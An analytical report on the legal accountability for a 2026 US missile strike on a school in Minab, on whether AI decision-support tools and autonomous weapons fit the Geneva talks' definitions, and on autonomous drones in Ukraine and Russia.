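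### What decision-support software changes

The duty to verify is the same whether planners use paper maps or the Maven Smart System. But Gbele argues in Völkerrechtsblog that when a decision-support system shapes the information, commanders must also assess whether the system is reliable. Having a person approve the target is not enough if that person sees only what an opaque or poorly tested program has selected.

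The duty of constant care may also require using such software. Margulies (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, cites an argument that the duty includes trying to use AI to give planners more information before an attack. The two positions are compatible, because if a program can compare old and new pictures of every target on a list, commanders may have to both use it and find out how often it misses a change.

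Marta Bo explained for the Asser Institute that military planners choose which datasets a platform like Maven draws on, and can have it flag old data and prompt further checks. She argued that configuring it badly would itself violate the duty to take precautions. CNN later reported that an automatic warning apparently did work, but people overrode it. If so, responsibility lies more with the commanders who decided that the software's warnings could wait than with whoever set it up.

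Automation bias can weaken a charge of recklessness, which requires awareness of a risk. The more an officer trusts the software, the less likely he is to consider that its recommendation may be wrong. He may still have been negligent, but negligence is generally not a war crime. It would then make more sense to look at the people who introduced the system. They decided how much time and training staff would get, and they could have known that staff tend to trust such recommendations too much, since researchers had described the tendency long before the war. If they foresaw wrongful strikes and accepted the risk, a charge of recklessness might fit them better than it fits the officer.

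Woodcock and Dorsey warn in Opinio Juris that the legal standard for commanders could gradually loosen. The law judges commanders against what a reasonable commander would do. If every military gets used to approving hundreds of targets a day, courts and military lawyers may come to regard a few minutes per target as reasonable, and errors that once looked careless would count as unavoidable. They argue that delay in the targeting process is useful because it gives people a chance to doubt. They also say that using information the military knew to be outdated is arguably reckless in itself. That goes a little too far, because almost all intelligence is somewhat outdated, and it matters how old it is and what anyone did to check it.

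Software could make responsibility harder or easier to trace. Bo warns that investigators may be unable to reconstruct why an AI system recommended a target, especially when much of the evidence is secret. But a computer can record which version of a file an officer opened, what warning appeared and who dismissed it. Strikes prepared on paper leave fewer traces. Bo recommends better logs for this reason. If Maven kept such logs, they could show whether the officers who bypassed the Minab warning understood it, which is what a prosecutor would most need to know.

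### State responsibility and individual guilt

A state can be responsible for an unlawful strike even if no individual is guilty of a crime. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which the United States has ratified, makes a state responsible for all acts of its armed forces and may require it to pay compensation for violations. The state's responsibility therefore doesn't depend on whether the fault was an analyst's, a commander's or shared by several offices. Human Rights Watch says full reparation includes rehabilitation as well as money. According to Global Issues, the UN mission called on both the United States and Iran to compensate their victims fully and prevent any repetition.

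Amann and Dannenbaum also separate legality from accountability. On 17 November they examined whether the strike violated international humanitarian law, and the next day they turned to US accountability in *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026). This order makes sense because the state's obligations follow from a violation, even if no court has found anyone guilty.

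The United States has paid for such mistakes before. After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, it paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and $28 million for the damage to the building. In 1996, without admitting legal liability, it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed when its navy shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It could make a similar payment for Minab without a trial.

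The state must also investigate. Just Security traces this duty to customary law and the Pentagon's own rules, and notes that a credible allegation is enough to trigger it. The Pentagon has investigated, but outsiders can't judge the quality of the investigation while the findings remain secret.

The easiest charge to prove against an individual would probably be dereliction of duty, including by neglect, which is a military offence under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice rather than a war crime. As Just Security explains, a prosecutor would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to perform it. The prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. But Article 92 applies only to uniformed personnel, so it would not cover the DIA's civilian analysts or the defense secretary, who cut the staff responsible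 for preventing civilian harm.

Commanders can also be criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes. Just Security considered this unlikely at Minab unless someone had specifically warned commanders about the misclassification. The Rome Statute is stricter, since military commanders can be liable if they should have known about the crimes. However, the doctrine applies only if subordinates committed a crime, and an honest mistake is not a crime.

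Employees of the companies that supply the software could be guilty of helping with a war crime, but generally only if they knew what they were contributing to. In civil cases, a 1988 Supreme Court decision protects contractors that built equipment to the government's specifications and disclosed the dangers they knew about. Palantir would probably rely on that decision if families sued, and its case would be stronger if its software had a working warning about old data.

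It is unclear which court would try anyone. The UN mission cannot bring criminal cases, as CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes, although prosecutors could use its findings. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the Rome Statute, but the International Criminal Court could still act if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case. Accepting jurisdiction might expose Iranian officials too, and the United States could veto a referral. That leaves mainly American courts and courts-martial, and the Kunduz case suggests that administrative punishment is more likely than a trial.

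Iran also had duties, because Article 58 of the Protocol and customary law require a state to keep civilians away from its military sites as far as feasible. On 16 March Amnesty International (2026) called on the Iranian authorities to do this immediately. The charge that Iran endangered the children has some force, because it let a school operate for about ten years in a former part of a naval compound, with the compound still next door. The new walls and separate gates made the school easier to recognise but no safer from a stray missile, though the missiles that hit it had not gone astray. Even if Iran violated its duty, the United States still had to verify the target, because one side's violation does not release the other from its obligations to civilians.

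## Whether the Minab strike involved an autonomous weapon

The duty to verify applies whatever the weapon, so lawyers could judge the Minab strike without deciding whether the weapon was autonomous. But the Geneva talks cover only lethal autonomous weapons, so the strike is a direct example of what delegates were discussing only if the missiles that hit the school belong in that category. Otherwise, people who cite the strike have to explain why it is a good comparison.

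### The working definition applied to the strike

The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

It is unclear whether Maven and the Tomahawk used at Minab counted as one system. A Tomahawk is a weapon, but the definition also covers technology that works together with one, and Maven's users can order an attack from the same screen where they view targets. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the law professor Sari (2026) distinguishes decision-support software, which informs a decision to use force, from an autonomous weapon, which applies the force itself. On that view, Maven and the missile were separate. But if Maven had sent coordinates directly to a launcher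 without a human decision in between, Maven and the missile together would have met the definition, although neither does alone.

Intelligence staff had identified the building as military years before the war. A Tomahawk can compare the ground below it with stored images to navigate, but the comparison can't show what a building is for. Sari's shorter article, *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), describes a paper by the GGE's chair that separates identification before a weapon's activation from identification afterwards, such as matching an object to a stored profile. All the known identification at Minab came before launch.

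People also selected the target. Maven's recommendation may have narrowed the choice considerably, but according to CNN, a senior officer still had to approve each target. An officer who trusted the recommendation too much would still have selected the target, even if poorly.

Only the engagement was the missile's own work, as it has been with cruise missiles for decades.

Drafts of the definition have differed on whether a weapon must "identify" a target to count as autonomous. The July 2024 wording, which the British disarmament group Article 36 (2024) welcomed, required only that a weapon could select and engage a target after activation. The GGE dropped "identify" from a later version in May 2025 and restored it that December. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records a concern that restoring the word would narrow the definition, because a state might give a person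 a token part in identification and then argue that its weapon wasn't autonomous. The Tomahawk meets neither version of the definition, because a person selected the target.

US policy would class a missile with fixed coordinates as semi-autonomous. According to Sari, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. This covers ordinary guided missiles, whether or not AI helped choose the target. When Le Poidevin, reporting for Reuters from Geneva on 3 March, wrote of concern about "AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons" in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, readers could have taken the term to mean weapons halfway to full autonomy.

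### Facts that would change the answer

The clearest would be evidence that nobody approved the strike. The leaks point the other way, but the Pentagon has not published the approval.

The answer could also change if commanders had approved only a category of target. On 4 September the GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded how the group understood its definition. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, a weapon falls outside the definition if the people planning the attack have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, but not if they have set only a category and the system determines which objects in it to attack. If a commander had authorised attacks on "Revolutionary Guard naval buildings", and software had turned this into coordinates and sent them to the ships, the combined system would probably have counted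 as an autonomous weapon. CNN's report that targets were approved individually makes this unlikely.

The strike might also have involved an autonomous weapon if it used a different missile. The US Navy has developed a Tomahawk with a sensor for finding moving ships, and a weapon like that might choose among several objects near its destination. Nobody has reported such a missile at Minab, and two direct hits on the centre of the same building look like the result of fixed coordinates.

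In den Bosch also said that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its designers' purpose. The exclusion for targets that people have chosen would still apply to an attack like the one on Minab, even though this test might seem to cover any targeting network that could fire by itself if someone removed the approval step.

The approving officer may have looked at the file for ten seconds, or Claude may have written the file. Either would make the strike look worse, because it would be evidence of poor human control over decision-support software, but neither would make the strike autonomous. Swissinfo made a similar point about the reported American use of AI to identify targets in the Middle East, which it said "does not rule out human control".

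### Three formulas for human control

Governments and campaigners disagree about how much people must still do when a machine takes over part of an attack, and they use three different phrases for this human role. In a hypothetical case, a reviewer has a file on a naval building that contains a recommendation to attack and a warning that the intelligence is old, but no recent picture.

Campaigners use the phrase "meaningful human control", which the NGO Article 36 introduced in 2013. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the GGE on 4 March, says that people must adequately understand a system's effects where they use it. They can do so only if the system is predictable and reliable and they can trace and explain its results. The statement also calls automation bias a threat to meaningful human control. The campaign's *Box V* (2026), from the same day, argues that nobody can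 be meaningfully accountable without such control.

The reviewer would therefore have to know why the software recommended the building and how old the information was. He would also need enough time to question the recommendation and the authority to refuse it. Approving the file without addressing the warning would not be enough. But the word "meaningful" does not set a minimum review time, and people could reasonably disagree about whether five minutes is enough.

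The rolling text sets out what "context-appropriate human judgement and control" requires. States should keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations. They should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The system must not significantly change its own mission without human intervention, and either people must be able to deactivate it in time or it must be able to disable itself. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the September session, Bonnie Docherty urged delegates to keep these details.

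Most of these measures are for weapons that find targets after launch, so they give little guidance to someone approving a fixed site. The most relevant is the requirement for a legal assessment by a human, which lawyers read in two ways. Sari thinks a human must answer for the assessment but need not carry out every part of it. He attributes a stricter reading to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), that a machine may never make the legal judgement. Our reviewer could rely on software checks under Sari's reading, provided he was entitled to trust them, but would have to make the legal judgement himself under the stricter one.

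The draft also called on states to reduce automation bias, train operators and provide understandable interfaces. These measures would have been useful at Minab, although the text covers only autonomous weapons. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the version that states adopted in September no longer mentions explainability or traceability, which a reviewer would need to question a recommendation. Türkiye stated for the record that it did not read the text as requiring constant direct control over a weapon. At a later preparatory session, covered in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that states should decide for themselves what form control takes.

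Under Directive 3000.09, the people who command or operate a weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force with it. The phrase does not include the word "control", and the appropriate level varies with the weapon. The crew of a Phalanx gun in automatic mode exercises its judgment when it switches the gun on, and need not do so again for each incoming missile.

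Under the American formula, our reviewer could decide quickly if the facts were clear. A quick approval despite a warning on the screen would still be difficult to defend, because the directive also requires people who authorise the use of these weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. The Tomahawk itself, however, easily satisfies the policy, since people choose where it goes.

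For a fixed building, the duty to verify the target is more useful than any of the three formulas, because an officer with complete control over a missile can still send it into a school.

### Four cases near the boundary

| Case | Who or what picks the particular target? | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| A person picks a building from a stale list | The person | No |
| Software proposes a target and a person approves it within seconds | The person formally, but perhaps the software in practice | No |
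| A loitering weapon searches an area for anything that fits a profile | The weapon | Yes |
| A drone finishes an attack after losing its link | The operator, if he chose the object before the link failed; otherwise the drone | Only if the drone picks the object |

The stale-list explanation does not require AI. Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the object is a lawful target, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the same one. When people choose the target in advance, as they did at Minab, they can finish all four tasks before launch.

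Lavender is the best-known example of rapid approval of targets. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although the army reportedly knew that the system was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

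Perez (2026), in *AI, international law, and the Minab test*, uses the reported 20 seconds per target to argue that human control can be "merely nominal". At that speed, one person could approve 1,000 targets in less than six hours. If 100 of them were wrong, checking whether each target was male would catch very few of the errors.

According to +972, Lavender itself marked people as suspected militants, and a reviewer could not easily check this from a photograph. At Minab, by contrast, one recent picture might have been enough to correct the target's label.

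Loitering weapons have existed for years. Israel's Harpy can fly to an area without any information about where its targets are. It circles, searches for radar signals and compares them with a library of enemy air-defence radars. It dives at the source if it finds a match, and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. People decide beforehand that such radars are lawful targets and set how close the match must be, but the Harpy selects the individual radar. The December rolling text explicitly states that setting these parameters does not exclude a weapon from its definition of an autonomous weapon.

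Lawyers disagree about how to verify a target that nobody has seen. According to Sari, the ICRC wants users to be satisfied, when they activate the weapon, that every possible strike will be lawful. Sari replies that users have no specific target to verify at that point, so part of the duty to verify must be met after launch. The weapon could return the decision to a person, do the checking itself, or break off the attack when the situation is beyond its abilities. Returning the decision to a person would lose much of the speed that made the weapon attractive.

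The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed allowing autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then goes back to carrying passengers before the strike. The school in Minab had also changed from military to civilian use, though much more slowly. An autonomous weapon searching for buildings that fitted an old profile could also hit one that had become civilian, and no one would know in advance which building it would hit.

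A drone that loses its link to its operator may or may not count as an autonomous weapon. Suppose an operator picks out one vehicle and jamming then cuts the signal. If the drone keeps following that vehicle and hits it, a person chose the target, and the drone has what engineers call terminal autonomy. If it instead searches for any vehicle of the same type, the drone selects the target and meets the definition of an autonomous weapon.

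Norway offered delegates a similar test on 1 September, according to the United Nations' machine transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Targeting a vehicle with a particular number plate, or "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road", would be a human choice, but targeting enemy vehicles in general would not. The test becomes difficult to apply when the chosen vehicle drives under some trees and two similar ones come out. The drone then has to select which one to follow, and the operator may never find out whether it followed the right one.

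A weapon is not autonomous just because its user can't control when it goes off. China pointed out at the same meeting that armies have had passively triggered weapons since the First World War, and that their users can't determine in advance exactly when they will go off.

### Approval in seconds or no approval

Campaigners see little difference between Lavender, as +972 described it, and a weapon like the Harpy. In both cases people set the general criteria and a machine finds the individual target. If the person who approves Lavender's targets almost never refuses, removing that person would change very little. UNODA listed a discussion on 1 September about "Military AI Beyond Weapons" and the "Retreat from 'Meaningful'", with a speaker from Stop Killer Robots. The title suggests a concern that a treaty limited to autonomous weapons could leave this kind of approval unregulated.

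Israel's delegation argued the opposite during the talks, though it was discussing the definition and not Lavender. It said that the essential question is who determines the target, and that once the people responsible have done so, they have already made the critical judgement.

That distinction is worth keeping for legal reasons. Someone who approves a particular target has a duty to verify it, and investigators can ask what that person saw and why he didn't check further. When a Harpy hits a radar, it may be that nobody ever considered that particular target. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users of such weapons probably won't know who or what they will strike, or when and where. The officers at Minab knew which building they were attacking, though not what was in it.

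An army can also improve an approval step by adding a recent picture, requiring a second opinion or blocking the approval of old records. None of these changes happens automatically, and a reviewer with 20 seconds may not use the extra information anyway. The number of bad recommendations reviewers reject would be a more useful test than the time they spend. An army could measure this by putting known errors into the list during an exercise and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they caught almost none, the campaigners would be right about the practical effect, even though a person still made every decision.

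If the definition included hurried approval, the same missile with the same software might count as autonomous only when the people approving its use were rushed. It seems better to call Lavender decision support and regulate the quality of the approval directly. A ban on weapons that choose their own targets would not have covered the Minab strike, which resembles the case of the stale list and, if Bloomberg's sources are right about Maven, partly resembles that of Lavender.

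## Autonomous drones and drone swarms in Ukraine

The missiles at Minab flew to coordinates that people had given them. The war in Ukraine gives advocates a second example, with weapons that need less human control. On 12 March Scheer, writing for the US opinion site ScheerPost, discussed the dead pupils and then Ukrainian drones that can finish an attack without a pilot. He presented autonomous weapons as the stage after AI-assisted targeting.

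His account of the drones relied on The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), for which the reporter C. J. Chivers visited arms makers, test ranges and front-line units over 18 months. Chivers was more cautious, reporting that at the end of 2025 drones under full human control still far outnumbered those with some autonomy and caused most battlefield wounds. No publicly known drone in the war automated every step of a mission.

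### How a drone finishes an attack by itself

Terminal autonomy, in which software takes over from the pilot for the last part of a drone's flight, is mainly a response to jamming. A pilot usually flies a small attack drone by radio while watching video from its camera. Jammers flood the radio frequencies with noise, and both armies put them around the most valuable targets, such as command bunkers, artillery and tanks, so the link tends to fail just as the drone gets close. Another solution is to control the drone through a long fibre-optic cable.

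A Ukrainian strike in 2025 near Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border, went like this:

1. A surveillance drone spotted signs that a Russian drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses. Jammers stopped two attacks with ordinary drones.
2. A pilot, Lipa, and his navigator, Bober, flew a third drone to the area. It was a Bumblebee, which has terminal autonomy. They compared its camera picture with a digital map and agreed on one building.
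3. Lipa flipped a switch, and the software locked on to the building and took over the steering.
4. The drone lost its link to the crew on the way down.
5. It kept correcting its heading and speed, hit an outside wall and exploded. It is unclear whether the blast hurt any soldiers.

The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics sells the same ability as a small module called Underdog, which attaches to other companies' drones. The pilot puts a square cursor over a car or a building, checks a close-up in a separate window and approves the attack. NORDA calls this "pixel lock". The software then follows the object and steers the drone towards it without needing to identify it, so the drone will also chase a civilian van that the pilot has mistaken for a military one.

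Chivers watched a test in which an unarmed drone chased a car along farm roads for half an hour. The pilot took back control at the last moment each time, so the drone never hit the car. The conditions were easy, with daylight, low speeds and no other traffic. In a real attack under jamming, the pilot might be unable to take back control.

The first modules could finish an attack from 400 metres away, and by summer 2025 the range was 2,000 metres. At 70 miles an hour, about the top speed Chivers gives for small attack drones, 400 metres takes 13 seconds and 2,000 metres takes just over a minute. The longer range makes jamming less effective but leaves more time for a civilian to walk up to the target after the pilot has decided to attack.

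### Numbers from manufacturers

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, leads the venture that supplies the Bumblebee. According to a company pamphlet, the drone had made more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025, and pilots told Chivers they had flown thousands more since. The pamphlet claims a direct-hit rate of "over 70-percent" when the software flies the final approach. DroneXL (2026), a trade site, repeated that rate without mentioning that it came from sales material. If the company counted only drones that had already locked on, the rate excludes any that crashed or were shot down earlier.

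A captain in Ukraine's Khartia Brigade, which uses the Bumblebee, said that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Such weapons can still have a high hit rate, because a drone with mediocre software can do better than a skilled pilot who has lost the connection to the drone.

The Bumblebee also draws green squares around possible targets in the video, including foot soldiers and bunkers, often before the pilot has noticed them. A person still has to designate the target, but the software influences where that person looks, so automation bias is a risk, as it was with Maven.

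NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 Underdog modules to front-line units by the end of 2025. X-Drone, another Ukrainian company, said it had provided more than 30,000 AI-enhanced weapons. Both figures are for deliveries, although DroneXL added them together and described the total as more than 80,000 weapons "deployed". Nobody has published how many of them flew or hit anything.

*Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said on 2 September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, or about 110 a day. The Hornet, apparently the same fixed-wing drone that Schmidt's venture was marketing in early 2025, can detect, track and attack targets automatically. It is unclear from this figure how often operators let it do so.

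### What makes a group of drones a swarm

A swarm is a group of drones that share data and use algorithms to divide up a task set by one operator. For example, an operator might mark a trench on a map and assign four drones to it. The drones exchange positions and camera data, and the software, rather than the operator, decides which should watch, which should attack and in what order. If one crashes, the software gives its job to another.

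Armies want autonomous drones and drone swarms because ordinary drone attacks are slow. One pilot flies one drone at a time, and the flight to the target often takes more than 20 minutes. When many Russian soldiers advance at once, some get away between attacks.

Pasika, a Ukrainian system from the company Sine Engineering, automates the first part of a drone's mission. Radio modems work out each drone's position several times a second from small differences in when signals arrive from known points. One pilot can launch dozens of drones, send them to a place and have them hover there. Pilots then take over and fly the drones by hand to attack targets that people have chosen. In the exercise Chivers watched, two teams gathered five drones this way.

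Other Ukrainian software gives drones more autonomy. Firstpost summarises a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report about three drones that flew towards a Russian position at night. Their software chose when to strike, and they attacked without direct human intervention. This may have been among the first uses of a swarm in combat, though the group was small. The software's reported decision was about timing, and the account does not describe the drones searching for a target.

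Well-timed strikes do not prove that a swarm carried them out. The Khartia Brigade destroyed a howitzer under a log roof with three Bumblebees and an ordinary drone. The first Bumblebee set fire to the camouflage netting, the second broke the roof, the ordinary drone flew inside, and the third Bumblebee scattered mines around the site. The strikes came no more than two minutes apart, but nothing in the brigade's account suggests that an algorithm assigned the jobs.

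### Drones that look for their own targets

Terminal autonomy and Pasika both leave the choice of target to a person, but X-Drone's long-range software can take over part of that choice. It helps a drone reach a distant area, such as a seaport, and then uses the camera to find a particular kind of object there, such as a fuel tank or a warship. The company's founder said that a drone could otherwise fly 500 kilometres and narrowly miss. The software mostly improves the aim if planners already know where the fuel tank is, but it may select which ship to hit if they send the drone to a harbour full of ships.

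The founder also said that X-Drone had developed quadcopters that could attack Russian soldiers with or without a person's approval. A pilot can abort an attack while connected to the drone, but if the link fails, the drone could continue to pursue targets on its own. Chivers could not determine whether this had happened.

Russia's systems are harder to assess because most of the information comes from its enemies or from advertising. *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*, a Reuters story carried by KSL in May 2025, cites the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, as saying that Russia had deployed some 3,000 Veter drones capable of "autonomously detecting and engaging targets". The developer's press release, as summarised by Army Recognition, says that the drone locks on and flies itself "once a target is identified", but not who identifies it. If the pilot does, the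 Veter has only terminal autonomy. Army Recognition also reports that the company was ready to produce up to 3,000 drones a month, so the institute's figure may have started as a claim about production capacity.

There is somewhat better evidence that another Russian drone, the V2U, selects its own targets. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that Ukraine's military intelligence service published details of the drone on 9 June 2025 and said it could search for and select targets by itself. Calibre Defence thought the hardware made this possible but warned that there was "likely a lot of nuance involved". CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* adds that captured V2Us lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. They also seemed to coordinate using visual markings,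 which would let a group work together without radio signals that an enemy could jam.

For a long time, most specialists thought full autonomy had not arrived. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* called full autonomy an aspiration, and Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reached the same conclusion after more than a dozen interviews.

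Two Ukrainian claims in the summer of 2026 challenged that view. The first concerns a mid-2024 test near the town of Chasiv Yar that became public only on 10 June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, said that ten drones in "Terminator mode" had cut their communications link, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them without human approval. The government has not confirmed this. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says that Ukraine officially has no such systems in service and that it prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack. The prohibition can't be that broad, since tens of thousands of Underdog modules use AI in that stage.

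The second claim came from Mykhailo Fedorov, whom President Zelensky had just dismissed as defence minister. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) quotes Fedorov as saying that Ukraine had tested a drone that chose its own targets, with no radio link to a pilot, in strikes on occupied Crimea. The drone was not in mass production. Fedorov strongly supports such weapons and was considering a job in the industry, but as defence minister he had been in a position to know about the test.

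### The attack in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It failed to get round a nearby building, hit a wall and exploded. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

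The New York Times reported on 24 August that AI had guided the drone. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), Ukrainian officials and drone experts said that people had programmed it to fly to that station. Once it was close, its software was supposed to choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that the one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. This makes a remote pilot very unlikely, but it doesn't prove that the drone chose its own target, because a drone can also fly to programmed coordinates without a pilot. The radio silence also means that the group was not a swarm that shares data by radio.

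Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers in the drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs. The computers cost a few hundred dollars. Nvidia doesn't sell them in Russia, but resellers do. They are powerful enough to recognise objects, but they can also help a drone navigate by comparing the ground with stored images. Ukraine has found the same model in a Russian cruise missile.

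The most important evidence is the unencrypted code on the drone's computer. Ukrainian officials said it listed the kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. If so, the software was meant to pick targets as well as navigate. But that reading comes from one side in the war, and Kramer does not describe anyone outside Ukraine checking it.

It is also less certain that the drone in the fatal attack matched the others in every respect. The forensic team said it had examined wreckage from that attack, but the two drones reporters saw were others that had failed to explode. Meduza noticed that the wreckage of the fatal drone did not appear in the Times article. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, said the attack "would be" the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians, but The Insider left out the conditional.

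Ukraine says that Russia has been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Ukrainians had found similar wreckage before 6 July. The evidence that Russia is testing them is therefore fairly strong, but the claim that this drone would have picked out a propane tank depends more on inference.

Even if the Ukrainian account is right in every detail, the three people died because someone sent an armed drone to a petrol station and it crashed on the way, not because of the machine's choice of target. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) has a headline that is accurate about the lack of a pilot but could suggest that nobody had chosen the station. How well the drone fits the GGE's definition depends on whether picking one object at a site that people have chosen counts as selecting a target.

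The March session in Geneva ended four months before the attack, so none of this could have influenced it. The news broke a week before the second session began on 31 August. In an Asia Times article published during that session, the researchers Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey cited the attack as a sign of a slide towards full autonomy.

### Why makers leave the last decision to a person

In March, every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said an operator always made the final decision to strike. Ihor Matviyuk of the drone maker Aero Center, who also commented on Minab, said this was to keep civilians from being hit. He also gave a practical reason, which was that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. He thought it would work better in a large offensive against targets in the open.

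One of the Bumblebee's test pilots also wanted to leave "the final judgment to the human being", and Schmidt said in 2024 that a weapon that made the decision on its own "would be terrible".

The companies have an interest in sounding responsible, and X-Drone is already an exception. The practical objection will also weaken as the software gets better at finding hidden vehicles. Matviyuk himself said that his company was working on autonomy and wanted to rely less on human operators. The concern about civilians will last longer, because software that can find every hidden truck may still be unable to determine whether the driver is a civilian.

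But Ukraine is also under strong pressure to have robots do more of the fighting. Pilots have become prime targets, the country is short of soldiers, and Fedorov argues that robots should fight wherever possible because this saves soldiers' lives. Nazar Bigun, a co-founder of NORDA, is uneasy about his work and told Chivers, "I think we created the monster," but he considers the work necessary for Ukraine's defence.

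A promise to leave the final decision to a person usually means only that a person chooses the target, not that anyone can stop the attack afterwards. If a drone with an Underdog module loses its link to the operator, it may hit a minute after the final human decision.

### Machine selection and the wrong record at Minab

| Case | Who chooses the target? | What guides the final approach? | Can anyone call it off? |
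|---|---|---|---|
| Minab | Officers, relying on a wrong record | The missile, towards fixed coordinates | Little chance after launch |
| Bumblebee or Underdog | The pilot | Software | The pilot, while the link lasts |
| Pasika | The pilot | The pilot | The pilot |
| X-Drone's long-range software | People choose the area and kind of target; software may choose the object | Software | Unclear; on its quadcopters, the pilot can while the link lasts |
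| Zaporizhzhia, by the Ukrainian account | People chose the petrol station; software was to choose the object | Software | No, since the drone had no antenna |

At Minab, a reviewer could have found the error in the target record before launch by checking one recent image. A drone that chooses its own target has no such record to check, so people have to look for mistakes earlier, in the images they use to train the software and the kinds of object they allow it to attack. A mistake there would affect every drone that runs the same software, whereas the wrong label at Minab applied to only one site.

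A drone with a camera has one advantage over a Tomahawk, which could not have detected children in the yard. Kramer mentions experts who argue that future weapons should be required to carry AI because, unlike an artillery shell, it can examine a target before striking. But software only responds to what its makers have trained it to detect. The Ukrainian investigators described a drone trained to find propane tanks, and they did not report any code that would make it avoid people.

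## What was said and decided at the Geneva talks

Delegates met in Geneva on Monday 2 March with neither the Ukrainian drones nor the school in Minab on the agenda. The GGE had ten days of formal meetings left, and its chair, Robert in den Bosch, wanted to spend them on the wording of the rolling text. According to the United Nations' machine transcript, he skipped the usual opening speeches, gave three minutes to anyone who insisted on making general remarks, and asked delegations not to make political statements unrelated to the subject.

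Russia also said it would accept the rules of procedure only if non-governmental organisations (NGOs) kept to their areas of expertise and made no accusations against states in speeches or working papers. In den Bosch took note of the condition, and nobody objected. Russia described it as the compromise the group had used in 2024 and 2025, so it was not a reaction to the strike. But it gave campaigners a reason to be careful, because an NGO that accused the United States of killing children in Minab could have started a dispute over whether NGOs should be allowed to speak at all.

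### Five days on the rolling text

From Monday to Wednesday, delegates went through all five boxes. Box I defines an autonomous weapon. The others cover how humanitarian law applies, what states should prohibit or restrict, and how they should ensure compliance and accountability. Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the chair handed out revised versions of Boxes I, II and III on Wednesday night. Delegates discussed the new Box I on Thursday morning and the new Box III from Thursday afternoon until Friday. They also met without civil society on Tuesday and Thursday evenings, so part of the negotiations has no public record.

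Delegates spent much of Monday morning discussing the word "identify" in Box I and a clause that Robert in den Bosch had added so that a weapon could still count as autonomous if a person had set its target parameters. Pakistan wanted the clause to mention "profiles" too, because engineers may load thermal shapes or image libraries while still designing the weapon.

Other delegations thought the clause covered too much. India worried that it would include fire-and-forget missiles. Israel said the group's focus clearly did not include, for example, a missile guided by GPS coordinates that a person has set. The United States proposed a sentence excluding any system if the people planning and conducting the attack have selected its targets.

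Two days earlier, US forces had fired missiles of that kind at Minab. Both delegations' proposals would have kept such a strike out of the talks, though there is no sign that either delegation was thinking of the school. The understanding the chair recorded in September is close to the American sentence.

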